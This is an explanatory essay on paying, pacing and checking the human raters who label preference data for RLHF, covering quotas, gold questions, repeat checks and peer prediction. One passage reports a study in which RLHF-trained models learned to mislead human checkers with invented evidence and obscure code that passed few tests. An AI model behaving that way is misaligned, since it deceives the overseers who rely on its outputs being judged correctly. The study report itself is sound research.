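### Comparing the pay schemes

| What the pay depends on | Distortion it invites | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a review | Warmer tone, little extra effort, less unpaid work later | Fairly strong for volume and warmer wording; mixed for star ratings; mostly observational for later work |
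| Each item completed | Skimming, and picking easy items | Good evidence that higher pay increases quantity; Mason and Watts found no gain in quality |
| Hours worked | Slow work, or pressure from managers to speed up | Little of it from rating tasks |
| Accuracy on items with known answers | Doing only enough to reach the target | Good for short tasks where effort helps, mainly from Ho and colleagues |
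| Agreement with other raters | Hiding unpopular opinions | One positive result among several schemes; little on honesty |
| Being the best in a group | Marking down rivals | One laboratory experiment |
| Nothing (a gift in advance) | Ratings given out of gratitude | One laboratory experiment by van Straaten |

The evidence on hourly pay comes mostly from other kinds of work. Ho and colleagues cite a study by the economist Edward Lazear of a company that fits car windscreens, where workers' performance improved markedly after the company switched from an hourly wage to a rate per windscreen. That is a good argument for piece rates in work where a bad job is soon noticed. Customers will come back if a windscreen leaks, but a careless label can go into the reward model's training data without anyone noticing. Ho and colleagues also mention an experiment on three-hour online jobs, in which people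 who accepted $3 an hour and then got an unexpected rise to $4 did better work than people promised either rate from the start. A vendor can't keep surprising its raters with raises, so this result offers little support for a permanent pay scheme.

A reward can affect ratings in two opposing ways, which helps reconcile the studies of reviews. It can make people write more warmly, and it can also bring in customers with less enthusiastic opinions. Airbnb's coupon lowered the average by 0.07 stars, but if it had also made every guest 0.07 stars more generous, the average would not have moved. Ratings are more likely to rise when people are rewarded for praise, as some of Amazon's seller-paid reviewers were in practice. They are more likely to fall when a neutral payer reaches satisfied customers who would not otherwise leave a review.

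Pay that gets people to do more may not get them to take more care. The coupon in the Chinese clothing experiment nearly tripled the number of reviews compared with a plain request, but the reviews weren't any longer. Extra labels are of little use to a developer if hurried raters all rely on the same shortcut.

For most preference labelling, an hourly wage with a bonus for accuracy on checkable items looks like the safest starting point. Raters have no reason to skim when they are paid by the hour, and the bonus gives them some reason to concentrate. But the bonuses that clearly worked in Ho and colleagues' experiments were twice the basic pay, and the tasks lasted only minutes. A 10% bonus on a full-time wage might do nothing, or it might work better than the 5-cent bonus did because it adds up to more money. The developer can find out by offering it to a random half of its raters.

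### Fair hourly pay

Whether a developer owes raters a decent wage is an ethical question that doesn't depend on how the wage affects the data. Raters give up their time, often without knowing how long an item will take until they have started it, and may lose pay if a client rejects their work. Ho and colleagues set their basic payment so that a reasonable effort would earn about $6 an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25. Even if Mason and Watts are right that people work just as accurately for less, the money a developer saves doesn't make low pay any fairer to raters.

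Assuming that fair pay will produce good data is equally risky. Higher flat pay improved accuracy in two of Ho and colleagues' tasks but made no difference to quality in Mason and Watts's experiments. It may help in ways that such short experiments can't detect, such as by retaining experienced raters. But a well-paid rater can still be careless or share the common taste for long answers.

The two aims can also conflict. Workers in the proofreading experiment were more careful when they feared they might not get paid, so a developer interested only in accuracy might keep them worried. That would be harsh, and the same experiment suggests it is unnecessary. Among workers who could earn the $1 bonus for accuracy, guaranteeing the basic 50 cents made no significant difference to the number of mistakes they found. With fewer than 200 people in each group, a small loss could have gone unnoticed.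 Still, a guaranteed wage with a bonus on top seems to keep most of the benefit of the threat without putting anyone's basic pay at risk.

Developers who pay per item often try to be fair by timing the work and setting a rate that gives a reasonable hourly wage on average, but this can underpay careful raters if others skim. Suppose half the raters take four minutes over a comparison and half take one, for an average of two and a half. To pay $15 an hour at that average speed, the developer sets the rate at 62.5 cents. The careful raters then earn $9.38 an hour and the skimmers earn $37.50. The developer should base the rate on the time that careful work takes, and include the hours raters spend reading instructions and taking tests. Skimmers will still earn more per hour. Hourly pay removes that difference, but the vendor still has to decide how much work to expect in an hour.

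## Setting quotas and time limits

An hourly wage won't stop raters from skimming if the vendor expects more comparisons in an hour than they can read carefully. Suppose a rater needs four minutes to judge a pair carefully and one minute to pick the longer answer without reading either. In an eight-hour day, the rater can judge 120 pairs carefully. If the vendor sets a quota of 150, the rater can meet it only by rushing 40 pairs, which leaves time to judge 110 carefully, ten fewer than without the quota.

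How much harm the 40 rushed labels do depends on whether the rater guesses or follows a shortcut.

### Guessing weakens a preference

Liu and colleagues describe a rater's care with a single number, the effort rate η. The rater judges an item with care with probability η and otherwise picks an answer at random. If a share $p$ of careful raters would prefer answer A, the share of labels that favour A is

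$$P(\text{label favours A})=\eta p+\frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

With η at 0.8 and a true preference of 90%, this gives 0.72 + 0.10, or 82%. The gap between the two answers' rewards in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.5, but A's reward is still higher. Because guesses can't reverse the order, a developer can make up for them by buying more labels. Reaching the same confidence about which answer is ahead takes roughly $1/\eta^2$ times as many labels, or about 1.6 times as many when η is 0.8 and four times as many when it is 0.5.

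Liu and colleagues assume for simplicity that a rater has the same η on every item. A fixed time limit makes that unlikely, because five minutes may be enough for a pair of short answers but too short for a pair of essays. Raters would then take the least care on the longest pairs, and the reward model would learn the weakest preferences there. A low η also needn't mean that a rater is lazy, since Liu and colleagues list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes of poor labels.

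### Shortcuts can reverse a preference

Now suppose that the rater picks the longer answer whenever there is no time to read. If $p$ is the share of careful raters who would prefer the longer answer, it wins with probability

$$P(\text{label favours the longer answer})=\eta p+(1-\eta)$$

With η at 0.8, the longer answer gets a majority of the labels whenever $p$ is above 37.5%. If 40% of careful raters prefer the longer answer, it gets 52% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score this worse answer slightly higher.

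For the rater with the eight-hour day, the quota determines η, and η determines how unpopular a longer answer can be and still win:

| Daily quota | Careful labels | Rushed labels | η | Support among careful raters above which the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 132 | 116 | 16 | 88% | 43% |
| 150 | 110 | 40 | 73% | 32% |
| 168 | 104 | 64 | 62% | 19% |
| 192 | 96 | 96 | 50% | 0% |

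Buying more labels of the same kind makes matters worse because it gives the developer unwarranted confidence. If 52% of 100 labels favor the longer answer, the margin of error is about ten points, and a sensible developer would treat the pair as a tie. If 52% of 10,000 labels favor it, the margin is about one point, and the developer would be confident that the longer answer is better.

Shortcuts can also make the data look cleaner by raising agreement between raters. If careful raters split evenly over a pair, any two of them agree half the time. If half the labels come from the length shortcut, two raters agree 62.5% of the time. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement this way.

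Real raters who rush probably guess sometimes and follow the shortcut at other times. With η still at 0.8, if half of the rushed labels are guesses and half follow the shortcut, the longer answer needs the support of about 44% of careful raters. The danger is smaller, but any lean toward longer answers in the errors still moves the threshold below 50%.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't express a real preference, and they found that inconsistent ratings in two datasets were systematically biased. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This is some evidence that unreliable labels contain systematic errors, but it doesn't show that quotas cause them, because raters can be inconsistent for reasons other than haste, such as having no settled opinion.

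### What hurried raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI judges in several languages, found that both slightly favoured the longer answer, people a little more than AI. Neither study isolates the effect of hurry. A longer answer is also sometimes better because it contains more, so *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on mathematics, where a correct answer can be short or long, and treats length as a bias only when verbosity makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

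Time pressure might also raise scores. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) timed its raters and found that they gave high ratings faster than low ones. If it takes longer to establish that an answer is bad, a rater who is behind schedule has a reason to give a high score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on judging under time limits. People checked a model's work from before and after RLHF. For a reading task, 35 people recruited through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right, with the model arguing for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and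 could run it on their own test cases.

| Task | What the RLHF reward imitated | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Votes on Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | A quick check with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people believed their errors more often. In the reading task, the trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly. In the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests people had time to write. The checkers were trying to judge correctly, and they used the full three minutes on the reading task. A correct verdict there paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50, but this bonus did not keep them from being misled.

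Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so we don't know how many of these mistakes a longer one would have prevented. The judgements behind the first reward came from people who had no time limit, and the model trained on them still became more misleading. The model therefore didn't learn to write bad answers from hurried raters, even though hurried checkers approved them. Removing the time limit is probably necessary for good labels on long material, but it may well not be enough.

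The more recent *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) brings together findings that longer answers are over-represented among those raters chose, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew of this kind. Two methods it discusses for correcting the skew afterwards made reward models less dependent on length but also less accurate overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where length matters. A model that can no longer gain reward through length may also come to rely on related cues, particularly flattery and confidence.

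Not all of this is the raters' fault, however. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) edited answers to exaggerate one surface feature at a time, for example by adding redundant phrases. Reward models and other automated judges disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of these comparisons. The features correlated positively with the models' preferences (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). So people can dislike padding when they see it in isolation, while a model trained on human choices still learns to favour it because padding was more common in the chosen answers. A developer whose reward model favours long answers should check the labels before attributing the problem to the quota.

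Extra time doesn't reduce every kind of error either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI system. Those who spent more time on the task were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also changed more labels that had been right. This was a correlation, and the slower people may have been more careful.

### Quotas and timers for AI raters

In 2023, Bloomberg obtained documents about the contractors who checked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. OSnews quotes Bloomberg's report as describing deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, under the guidelines some raters were to rely on what they knew or a quick web search and did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One training example concerned doses of a blood pressure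 drug. A rater who follows those instructions will tend to reward a dose that sounds right, even if it is wrong.

Responding to raters' complaints that year, a Google spokesperson told NPR, in a story carried by KQED, that suppliers manage all employment terms for raters, including pay and benefits. The reply did not address timers. Appen, the vendor in question, did not respond to NPR.

The broadest first-hand evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the 69% who had to meet an average estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week.

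In the interviews, one former rater for the platform Outlier described being expected to average five minutes a task and then getting an essay to read, grade and comment on. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the rater earned nothing for it. A contractor on Google projects recalled a manager warning that raters would lose their jobs unless they worked faster, because the company had not yet secured the project. If that account is right, the vendor based the time limit on its attempt to win business rather than on any measurement of how long the work took.

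The union recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances are probably over-represented, and the sample includes content moderators and writers as well as raters. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how common tight limits are. But the respondents' accounts are consistent with those of the ten Google raters who told the *Guardian* that their deadlines kept getting tighter.

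Software can create time pressure without a formal quota. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes a job he began in late 2025, matching images, writing prompts and reviewing AI output. He had to install a program that scored his productivity by how much he moved his mouse, and a score below 65% put him at risk of losing access to work. He began sliding the mouse around while he read, and then stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching video. Some tasks also had timers, and the system gave the work to someone else if he ran over. This is one man's account, but the incentive is easy to follow. A rater who wanted to be careful avoided the tasks that most needed care because they could lower his score.

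Amazon's Vine programme set a much looser deadline, giving members 30 days to review the one or two products they picked each month. By comparison, a rater who does five-minute tasks for 29 paid hours, the median week in the union's survey, finishes about 350 tasks in that week. Vine members could have satisfied the rule with two careless sentences, but they had time to use the product and no reason to rush. Vine ratings showed no significant inflation, though nobody tested whether the deadline contributed to that.

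### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who is short of time can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. That estimate is old and covers writing rather than choosing between answers, so it is weak evidence of how many raters do this now. Raters who must explain each choice in a sentence or two can also have the chatbot write the explanation.

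Raters who copy their verdicts from the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes, unlike raters who guess. In *PARIKSHA*, the AI judges favoured longer answers, as the human raters did. The developer also pays human wages for labels it could have generated itself for much less.

Having raters review a chatbot's verdict instead of copying it is still risky. In *Bias in the Loop*, accuracy fell to 31% on suggestions whose errors people could spot only by understanding the labelling rules. It seems better to let raters use search and other fact-checking tools, to forbid tools that choose a winner, and to give raters enough time that they aren't tempted to use one.

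### Setting a workable pace

A developer should find out how long careful work takes before setting a target. It can run a separate pilot for each type of question, with hourly pay and no visible clock. Raters will differ widely in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each read 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes a pair, but one person's median was under two minutes and another's was seven. A limit set at the overall median would have cut off half of all judgements and more than half of the slowest reader's.

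New raters also speed up for innocent reasons. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that workers judging the truth of public statements got faster over the first four and then kept a steady pace. The developer should exclude the first few items from its timings and give beginners more time. It can also use a pilot to answer the question that Wen and colleagues left open, by giving a random half of the raters three minutes and the other half ten, then comparing how often each half picks the longer answer.

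The time allowed and the pay should then rise with the number of words. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs twelve minutes just to read a 3,000-word pair, and more time to look things up and explain the choice. *Counting on Consensus* likewise recommends basing hourly rates on observed completion times, paying more for complex items and avoiding tight caps. Some time limit may be necessary to release abandoned tasks, but it can be generous, and raters should still be paid for the time they spent on tasks that expire.

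Raters also need to be able to skip an item without harming their statistics. Android Authority quotes an earlier Google instruction telling raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. The change gets more items labelled, but a rater who can follow only the prose of a technical answer will judge it on the prose. Raters should also be able to give "not enough time" as a reason for skipping. If they choose it mostly on long pairs, the limit is too short for those pairs.

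A cap on daily volume protects against fatigue, but no good evidence supports a particular number. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of tweets in batches. By the fifth to seventh batches, two of them were giving significantly longer runs of the same label, which suggests that their attention was slipping. A developer could look for when such runs start to lengthen during a shift and set the cap below that point.

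Caps can hurt raters and may not limit their total work. Appen restricted its Google raters to 29 hours a week, which left them without health insurance or sick leave. In the union's survey, 55% of workers had at least one other job, so a rater who reaches one vendor's cap may keep working elsewhere. A cap is fairer, and more likely to work, if raters can live on what they earn within it.

Speed alone is a poor warning sign in the logs. The tweet study found that faster labelling did not itself explain lower quality, and the story researchers kept their fastest reader's ratings partly because that person's pace was steady. Checking whether time rises with length is more informative. A quick reader may finish a 400-word pair in 90 seconds, but a rater who also spends 90 seconds on a 3,000-word pair can't have read it. Finishing times that bunch just below the limit suggest that raters are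 stopping because time is running out. The developer should also assign pairs at random to the first and last hours of a shift and compare how often raters pick the longer answer in each. If the share rises from 52% to 60%, the pairs can't explain the change, and the developer should keep the late labels out of the training data until someone has rejudged a sample of them without a quota.

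## Checking the raters' work

Finishing times can show that a rater didn't read a pair, but to judge the label itself, a developer has to compare it with something else, such as an expert's choice, an answer fixed in advance or the same rater's choice a week earlier. The right comparison depends on what would make the label correct.

### What counts as correct

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases its staff have no time to decide, so a label is wrong if the staff would have chosen differently. Under the evidence model, raters tell the developer something it doesn't know, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, raters represent the public, so they decide how the chatbot should behave, and the developer should accept their decision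 even when it disagrees.

Each role calls for a different question. If a chatbot tells a crude joke, the developer could ask raters whether the joke breaks company policy (extension), whether most people would find it offensive (evidence), or whether a chatbot should be able to tell it (authority).

Testing raters against the developer's own labels makes sense if their job is to extend the developer's judgement. Checking whether raters agree with each other is also reasonable for that job, and when they are giving evidence about facts, because a disagreement then means that somebody is wrong. Coyne argues that neither test suits a developer that wants to learn the public's preferences or let the public decide. People disagree about such things, and their disagreement is part of what the developer needs to know.

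OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, fits the extension model well. The researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, so someone who often disagreed with them would be a poor stand-in, whatever the merits of that person's opinions. They used 75% agreement with their labels as a soft cut-off for applicants, compared applicants' rankings with their own, and scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts. They also answered raters' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room.

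The same screening would defeat the purpose of a pool meant to represent the public. If 60% of the public agreed with the researchers on 85% of comparisons, and the other 40% agreed on only 65%, the public as a whole would agree with the researchers 77% of the time. A strict 75% cut-off would remove everyone in the second group, leaving raters who agree with the researchers 85% of the time. The developer would then be collecting mostly its own opinions and might mistake them for a public consensus.

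Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, let raters decide for themselves in the same year what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. They picked people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one checked more thoroughly. Coyne classes this approach under the evidence model, but notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which mixed the researchers' own judgement into the evidence.

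When instructions are vague, careful raters can disagree and look careless. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but they weren't clearly told whether to apply OpenAI's standards, the public's or their own. Two conscientious people could disagree simply because they read that instruction differently. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often agree so little, and recommends splitting the work by dimension, so that a developer could ask specialists about accuracy, trained staff about policy and a representative group about questions of value. Each part can then have its own checks.

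### Expert audits

In an expert audit, the developer draws a random sample of a rater's labels, asks an expert to judge the same pairs, and counts how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues work out what this count reveals about η, the share of pairs judged with care. A careless label, being a coin flip, matches the expert's half the time. The expected share of matches is

$$P(\text{match with expert})=\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}$$

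Here $\bar c$ is the average, over all pairs, of

$$c=4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of careful raters who prefer the first answer and $p_e$ is the probability that the expert prefers it. If both are 77%, $c$ is about 0.3. It is close to 1 when nearly everyone prefers the same answer, and zero when either the raters or the experts are evenly split.

When $\bar c$ is 0.3, a rater who is always careful matches the expert 65% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches 62% of the time. A test that has a 90% chance of passing the first rater and a 5% chance of passing the second needs about 2,200 audited pairs. At four minutes a pair, an expert would need nearly 150 hours to assess one rater.

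Liu and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 audits per rater would reduce errors to a reasonable level on three real datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A fourth dataset, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These figures are lower because they describe the best any test could do, even with knowledge of how careful raters would split on every pair. A real auditor would not know those splits, which the researchers approximated using existing preference probabilities or reward models. Even so, a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would need a few hundred audits each week. The researchers point out that a developer that can afford this could pay the experts to label the data instead, but would then have to find a way to check the experts.

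Raters can pass an audit by learning what the expert likes. This is good work under the extension model, but if the developer wants independent opinions, it destroys the information those opinions would provide. Audits can also penalise careful raters. If the expert likes blunt advice about relationships and most people prefer gentler advice, $c$ is negative on those questions. When $c$ is −0.1, a careful rater matches the expert 45% of the time, less often than someone flipping a coin.

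### Gold questions

Gold questions are pairs with an answer fixed in advance, which the developer mixes into a rater's normal work. They make the test more sensitive because the developer can choose pairs on which careful people rarely disagree. If careful raters get 95% of them right, $\bar c$ is 0.9, and the developer can tell the same two raters apart with about 90 gold questions instead of 2,200 audits.

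Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they use a reward model to calculate the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other in each unlabelled pair, then select the pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%. In most of the six existing datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. Since some of the remaining choices could be wrong, they suggest that experts review the selected questions before use.

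They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like any other pair. The rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

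| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, among people who passed | Among people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like normal work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, but the gaps differ by only four percentage points, less than a third of one question out of seven. With 45 people in each condition, that could easily be chance. Someone flipping a coin would also pass two gold questions a quarter of the time. The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the experiment can't show whether passing predicts care on pairs that are harder to judge.

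In general, gold questions can miss raters who skim. Such a rater may still notice that one answer explains how to smuggle weapons and the other refuses, but may give no real thought to two decent answers about tax that a careful person would need several minutes to compare.

Raters can also learn to recognise gold questions. If three people see each ordinary pair but all 500 raters see the same ten gold questions, anyone who compares notes with a few colleagues will soon identify them. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend having between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. A developer can also retire old questions and give different sets to different raters.

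If the developer chooses gold questions with a reward model that favours length, the longer answer will be "correct" too often, and a rater who always picks it will pass. The developer should make sure that the shorter answer is right in at least half of the gold questions. It could also include confident answers that are wrong, and flattering ones that are unhelpful.

Gold questions can still be useful with a representative group if they test reading rather than opinion. For instance, asking which answer mentions a phone number shows whether someone read both answers, and it doesn't reward any view about which is better.

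### Repeat checks

A repeat check compares raters with themselves. The developer shows someone the same pair twice, usually far apart, and counts how often the two labels match. Liu and colleagues suppose that a careless rater matches half the time and that a careful one contradicts an earlier choice with probability δ/2. The expected share of matches is then

$$P(\text{match with self})=\frac12+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

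With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater matches their earlier answer 95% of the time, and a rater with η at 0.8 does so 86% of the time. About 90 repeats are enough to tell the two apart with the same error rates as before. These take about six hours of the rater's time and no expert time. Repeat checks also don't penalise raters for unusual opinions, so they suit a representative group better than the other checks do.

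The repeat check's advantage over audits depends heavily on δ. If careful raters change their minds on a quarter of pairs, δ is 0.5 and the number of repeats needed rises to almost 700. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, and argue that repeat checks help most on datasets where people are closely divided. This is convincing if people have firm but different tastes. But people can also be divided because the answers are nearly equal and each person could choose either one. If every careful rater had a 77% chance of preferring answer A each time they saw a pair, they would repeat their choice only 65% of the time, and the repeat check would be no better than the expert audit. A developer can measure δ directly by giving a few raters plenty of time, good pay and some repeated pairs.

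The bigger problem is that a rater can be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match their own earlier choices every time. A rater who judges half of the pairs carefully and picks the longer answer in the rest will match 97.5% of the time, while one who judges every pair carefully will match 95% of the time. The check ranks the careless rater above the careful one, and if it affects pay, it rewards raters for simply picking the longer answer.

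Swapping the positions of the answers when a pair is repeated exposes anyone who always clicks on the left. Waiting several days before the repeat makes it harder for raters to recognise the pair and repeat their old choice from memory, although they can still keep notes. Neither measure exposes raters who always pick the longer answer, so a developer should combine repeats with gold questions in which the shorter answer is right.

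### Agreement with other raters

Many developers have several people judge each pair, so they can count how often a rater agrees with the others at no extra cost. But the other raters may be careless too, so this is a weaker test than an expert audit. By the reasoning behind the audit formula, if $\bar c$ is 0.3 and the others are careful on 80% of pairs, a fully careful rater agrees with any one of them 62% of the time, and one who is also careful on 80% of pairs agrees 59.6% of the time.

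Comparing each rater with a large majority reduces the noise, but paying raters for agreement still discourages sincere minority opinions. If most raters pick the longer answer, the careful raters become the outliers, and a vendor that fires outliers will lose its best raters.

### Checking anonymous users

None of these checks works well with ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user wrote the question, so OpenAI can't insert a gold question or require a second judgment, and experts can't review millions of unique conversations.

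Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Over many votes, an attentive user should pick the stronger model's answers more often, while someone clicking at random will pick each model half the time. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer in a share μ of cases, then

$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model})=\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

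With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50 votes, and a user who clicks at random picks it about 25 times. An algorithm uses everyone's votes to estimate how attentiveness varies across the whole group, then estimates it for each user. The developer discards the votes of users whose estimated attentiveness is low.

In tests with 400 simulated users who cast 50 votes each, Cai and Li kept the most attentive 80% and trained a model on their votes. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% in one test and from 67% to 68% in another. It made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because attentive users then have no favourite either. A reward model simulated the attentive users, and the inattentive users' votes were random, so the tests provide little evidence about real people who use shortcuts.

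The method also requires a value for μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or attentive on only a fifth of votes if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts estimate μ by labelling a few tens of pairs, but with 50 pairs and a true value of 0.74, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Their main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, but someone who mostly asks for recipes may see little difference between two models that differ greatly at programming. Cai and Li do discuss ways to group users whose questions differ.

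A user who always picks the longer answer will look attentive if the stronger model tends to write more. The filter will also remove users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style, mistaking them for careless ones. A developer should never use the filtered votes as evidence that the stronger model is better, because the filter keeps people partly for having voted for it.

Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with points or badges. That would give users a reason to work out which model the developer considers stronger and vote for any response that sounds like it.

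### Turning a check into pay

Developers can base raters' pay on the results of a check. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of contract. A threshold contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes enough items, such as 45 of 50 repeats. With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater would miss this bonus about 4% of the time, while one with η at 0.8 would still earn it about 28% of the time. Under a proportional contract, which the researchers call linear, pay rises steadily with the share of items passed.

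Proportional pay has to be steep if the check is noisy. Suppose a rater values the effort of being careful on another 1% of a batch at 20 cents. In a repeat check with δ at 0.1, that care raises the expected match rate by only 0.45 percentage points, so each point of agreement must pay 44 cents to justify the effort. In an expert audit with $\bar c$ at 0.3, each point must pay $1.33. If the developer checks 50 items, luck will typically move a rater's pay up or down by about $2 with repeats and about $9 with audits. Raters who dislike risk will want a higher average wage to accept such swings.

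Liu and colleagues measure each contract's loss to the developer against an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how careful the rater is. With $n$ checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under the proportional contract and to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the threshold contract. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the loss to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to about 44% with a threshold. They prove that no contract can improve faster than the proportional one. You can't tell from these rates which contract is better at 50 checks, because the starting losses may differ.

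The threshold contract improves slowly as checks are added because raters adjust their effort. Once they are comfortably above the cut-off, extra care hardly affects their chance of the bonus, so they ease off. With more checks, luck matters less, so they can aim closer to the cut-off. They therefore still face a real risk of missing the bonus, and the developer has to compensate them for it.

The result assumes that raters dislike risk, can choose any level of care, and pick the level that best balances pay and effort. It also assumes that each further improvement in care takes at least as much effort as the last, and that the developer knows enough about raters' preferences to predict their response. If raters don't mind risk, proportional pay achieves the ideal with any number of checks. If they can choose only among a few fixed levels of care, the threshold contract's loss shrinks much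 faster, as Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed earlier. Liu and colleagues illustrate the theory with calculations based on real preference datasets and assumed attitudes to money and effort, not with an experiment on paid raters.

According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, a developer can also set a bonus threshold that keeps the rater's chosen level of care within a fixed distance of a target, but proportional pay doesn't guarantee this. Thresholds are also easier to explain, and they improved accuracy in the proofreading experiments on Mechanical Turk. A reasonable compromise is to pay the bonus in several steps, so that one unlucky item costs a rater a small part of it instead of all of it.

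Both contracts reward whatever the check measures, and the theory doesn't account for raters taking shortcuts. If pay depended only on repeat checks, the largest bonuses would go to raters who always use the same shortcut.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to pay people for honest opinions when there is no right answer to check them against. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for settings such as online product ratings. They begin by showing why paying people to agree with one another fails.

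In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one satisfies 45%, so 65% of buyers are satisfied overall. One buyer's disappointment is evidence that the product is poor, which lowers the chance that the next buyer will be satisfied from 65% to 54%. That is still more than half, so if the site pays buyers for matching the next report, a disappointed buyer is more likely to be paid for claiming to be satisfied.

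Miller and colleagues instead have the site turn each report into a prediction. If a buyer reports being disappointed, the site calculates a 54% chance that the next buyer will report being satisfied. If the buyer reports being satisfied, it calculates a 71% chance. It then looks at the next buyer's report and scores the first buyer by the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to that outcome. A disappointed buyer who is honest can expect

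$$0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46\approx-0.69$$

and one who claims to be satisfied can expect

$$0.54\ln 0.71+0.46\ln 0.29\approx-0.75$$

Honesty now pays better because a false report makes the site too confident about the next buyer. The scores are negative, but the site can add a constant so that everyone earns something. It can also multiply the scores to make honesty worth more, or to cover the effort of forming an opinion. The table assumes the site pays $2 plus the score in dollars.

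| What buyers do | Expected score | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| A disappointed buyer says so, and others are honest | −0.69 | $1.31 |
| A disappointed buyer claims to be satisfied, and others are honest | −0.75 | $1.25 |
| Everyone is honest (average over all buyers) | −0.63 | $1.37 |
| Everyone always reports being satisfied | −0.34 | $1.66 |

The last row shows a serious flaw. If everyone always reports being satisfied, the site's 71% prediction always comes true, and each buyer earns more than if everyone were honest. A buyer who honestly reported disappointment would earn only $1.38, so nobody gains by doing so. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because each buyer is doing what pays best given what the others do, but the reports contain no information about the product.

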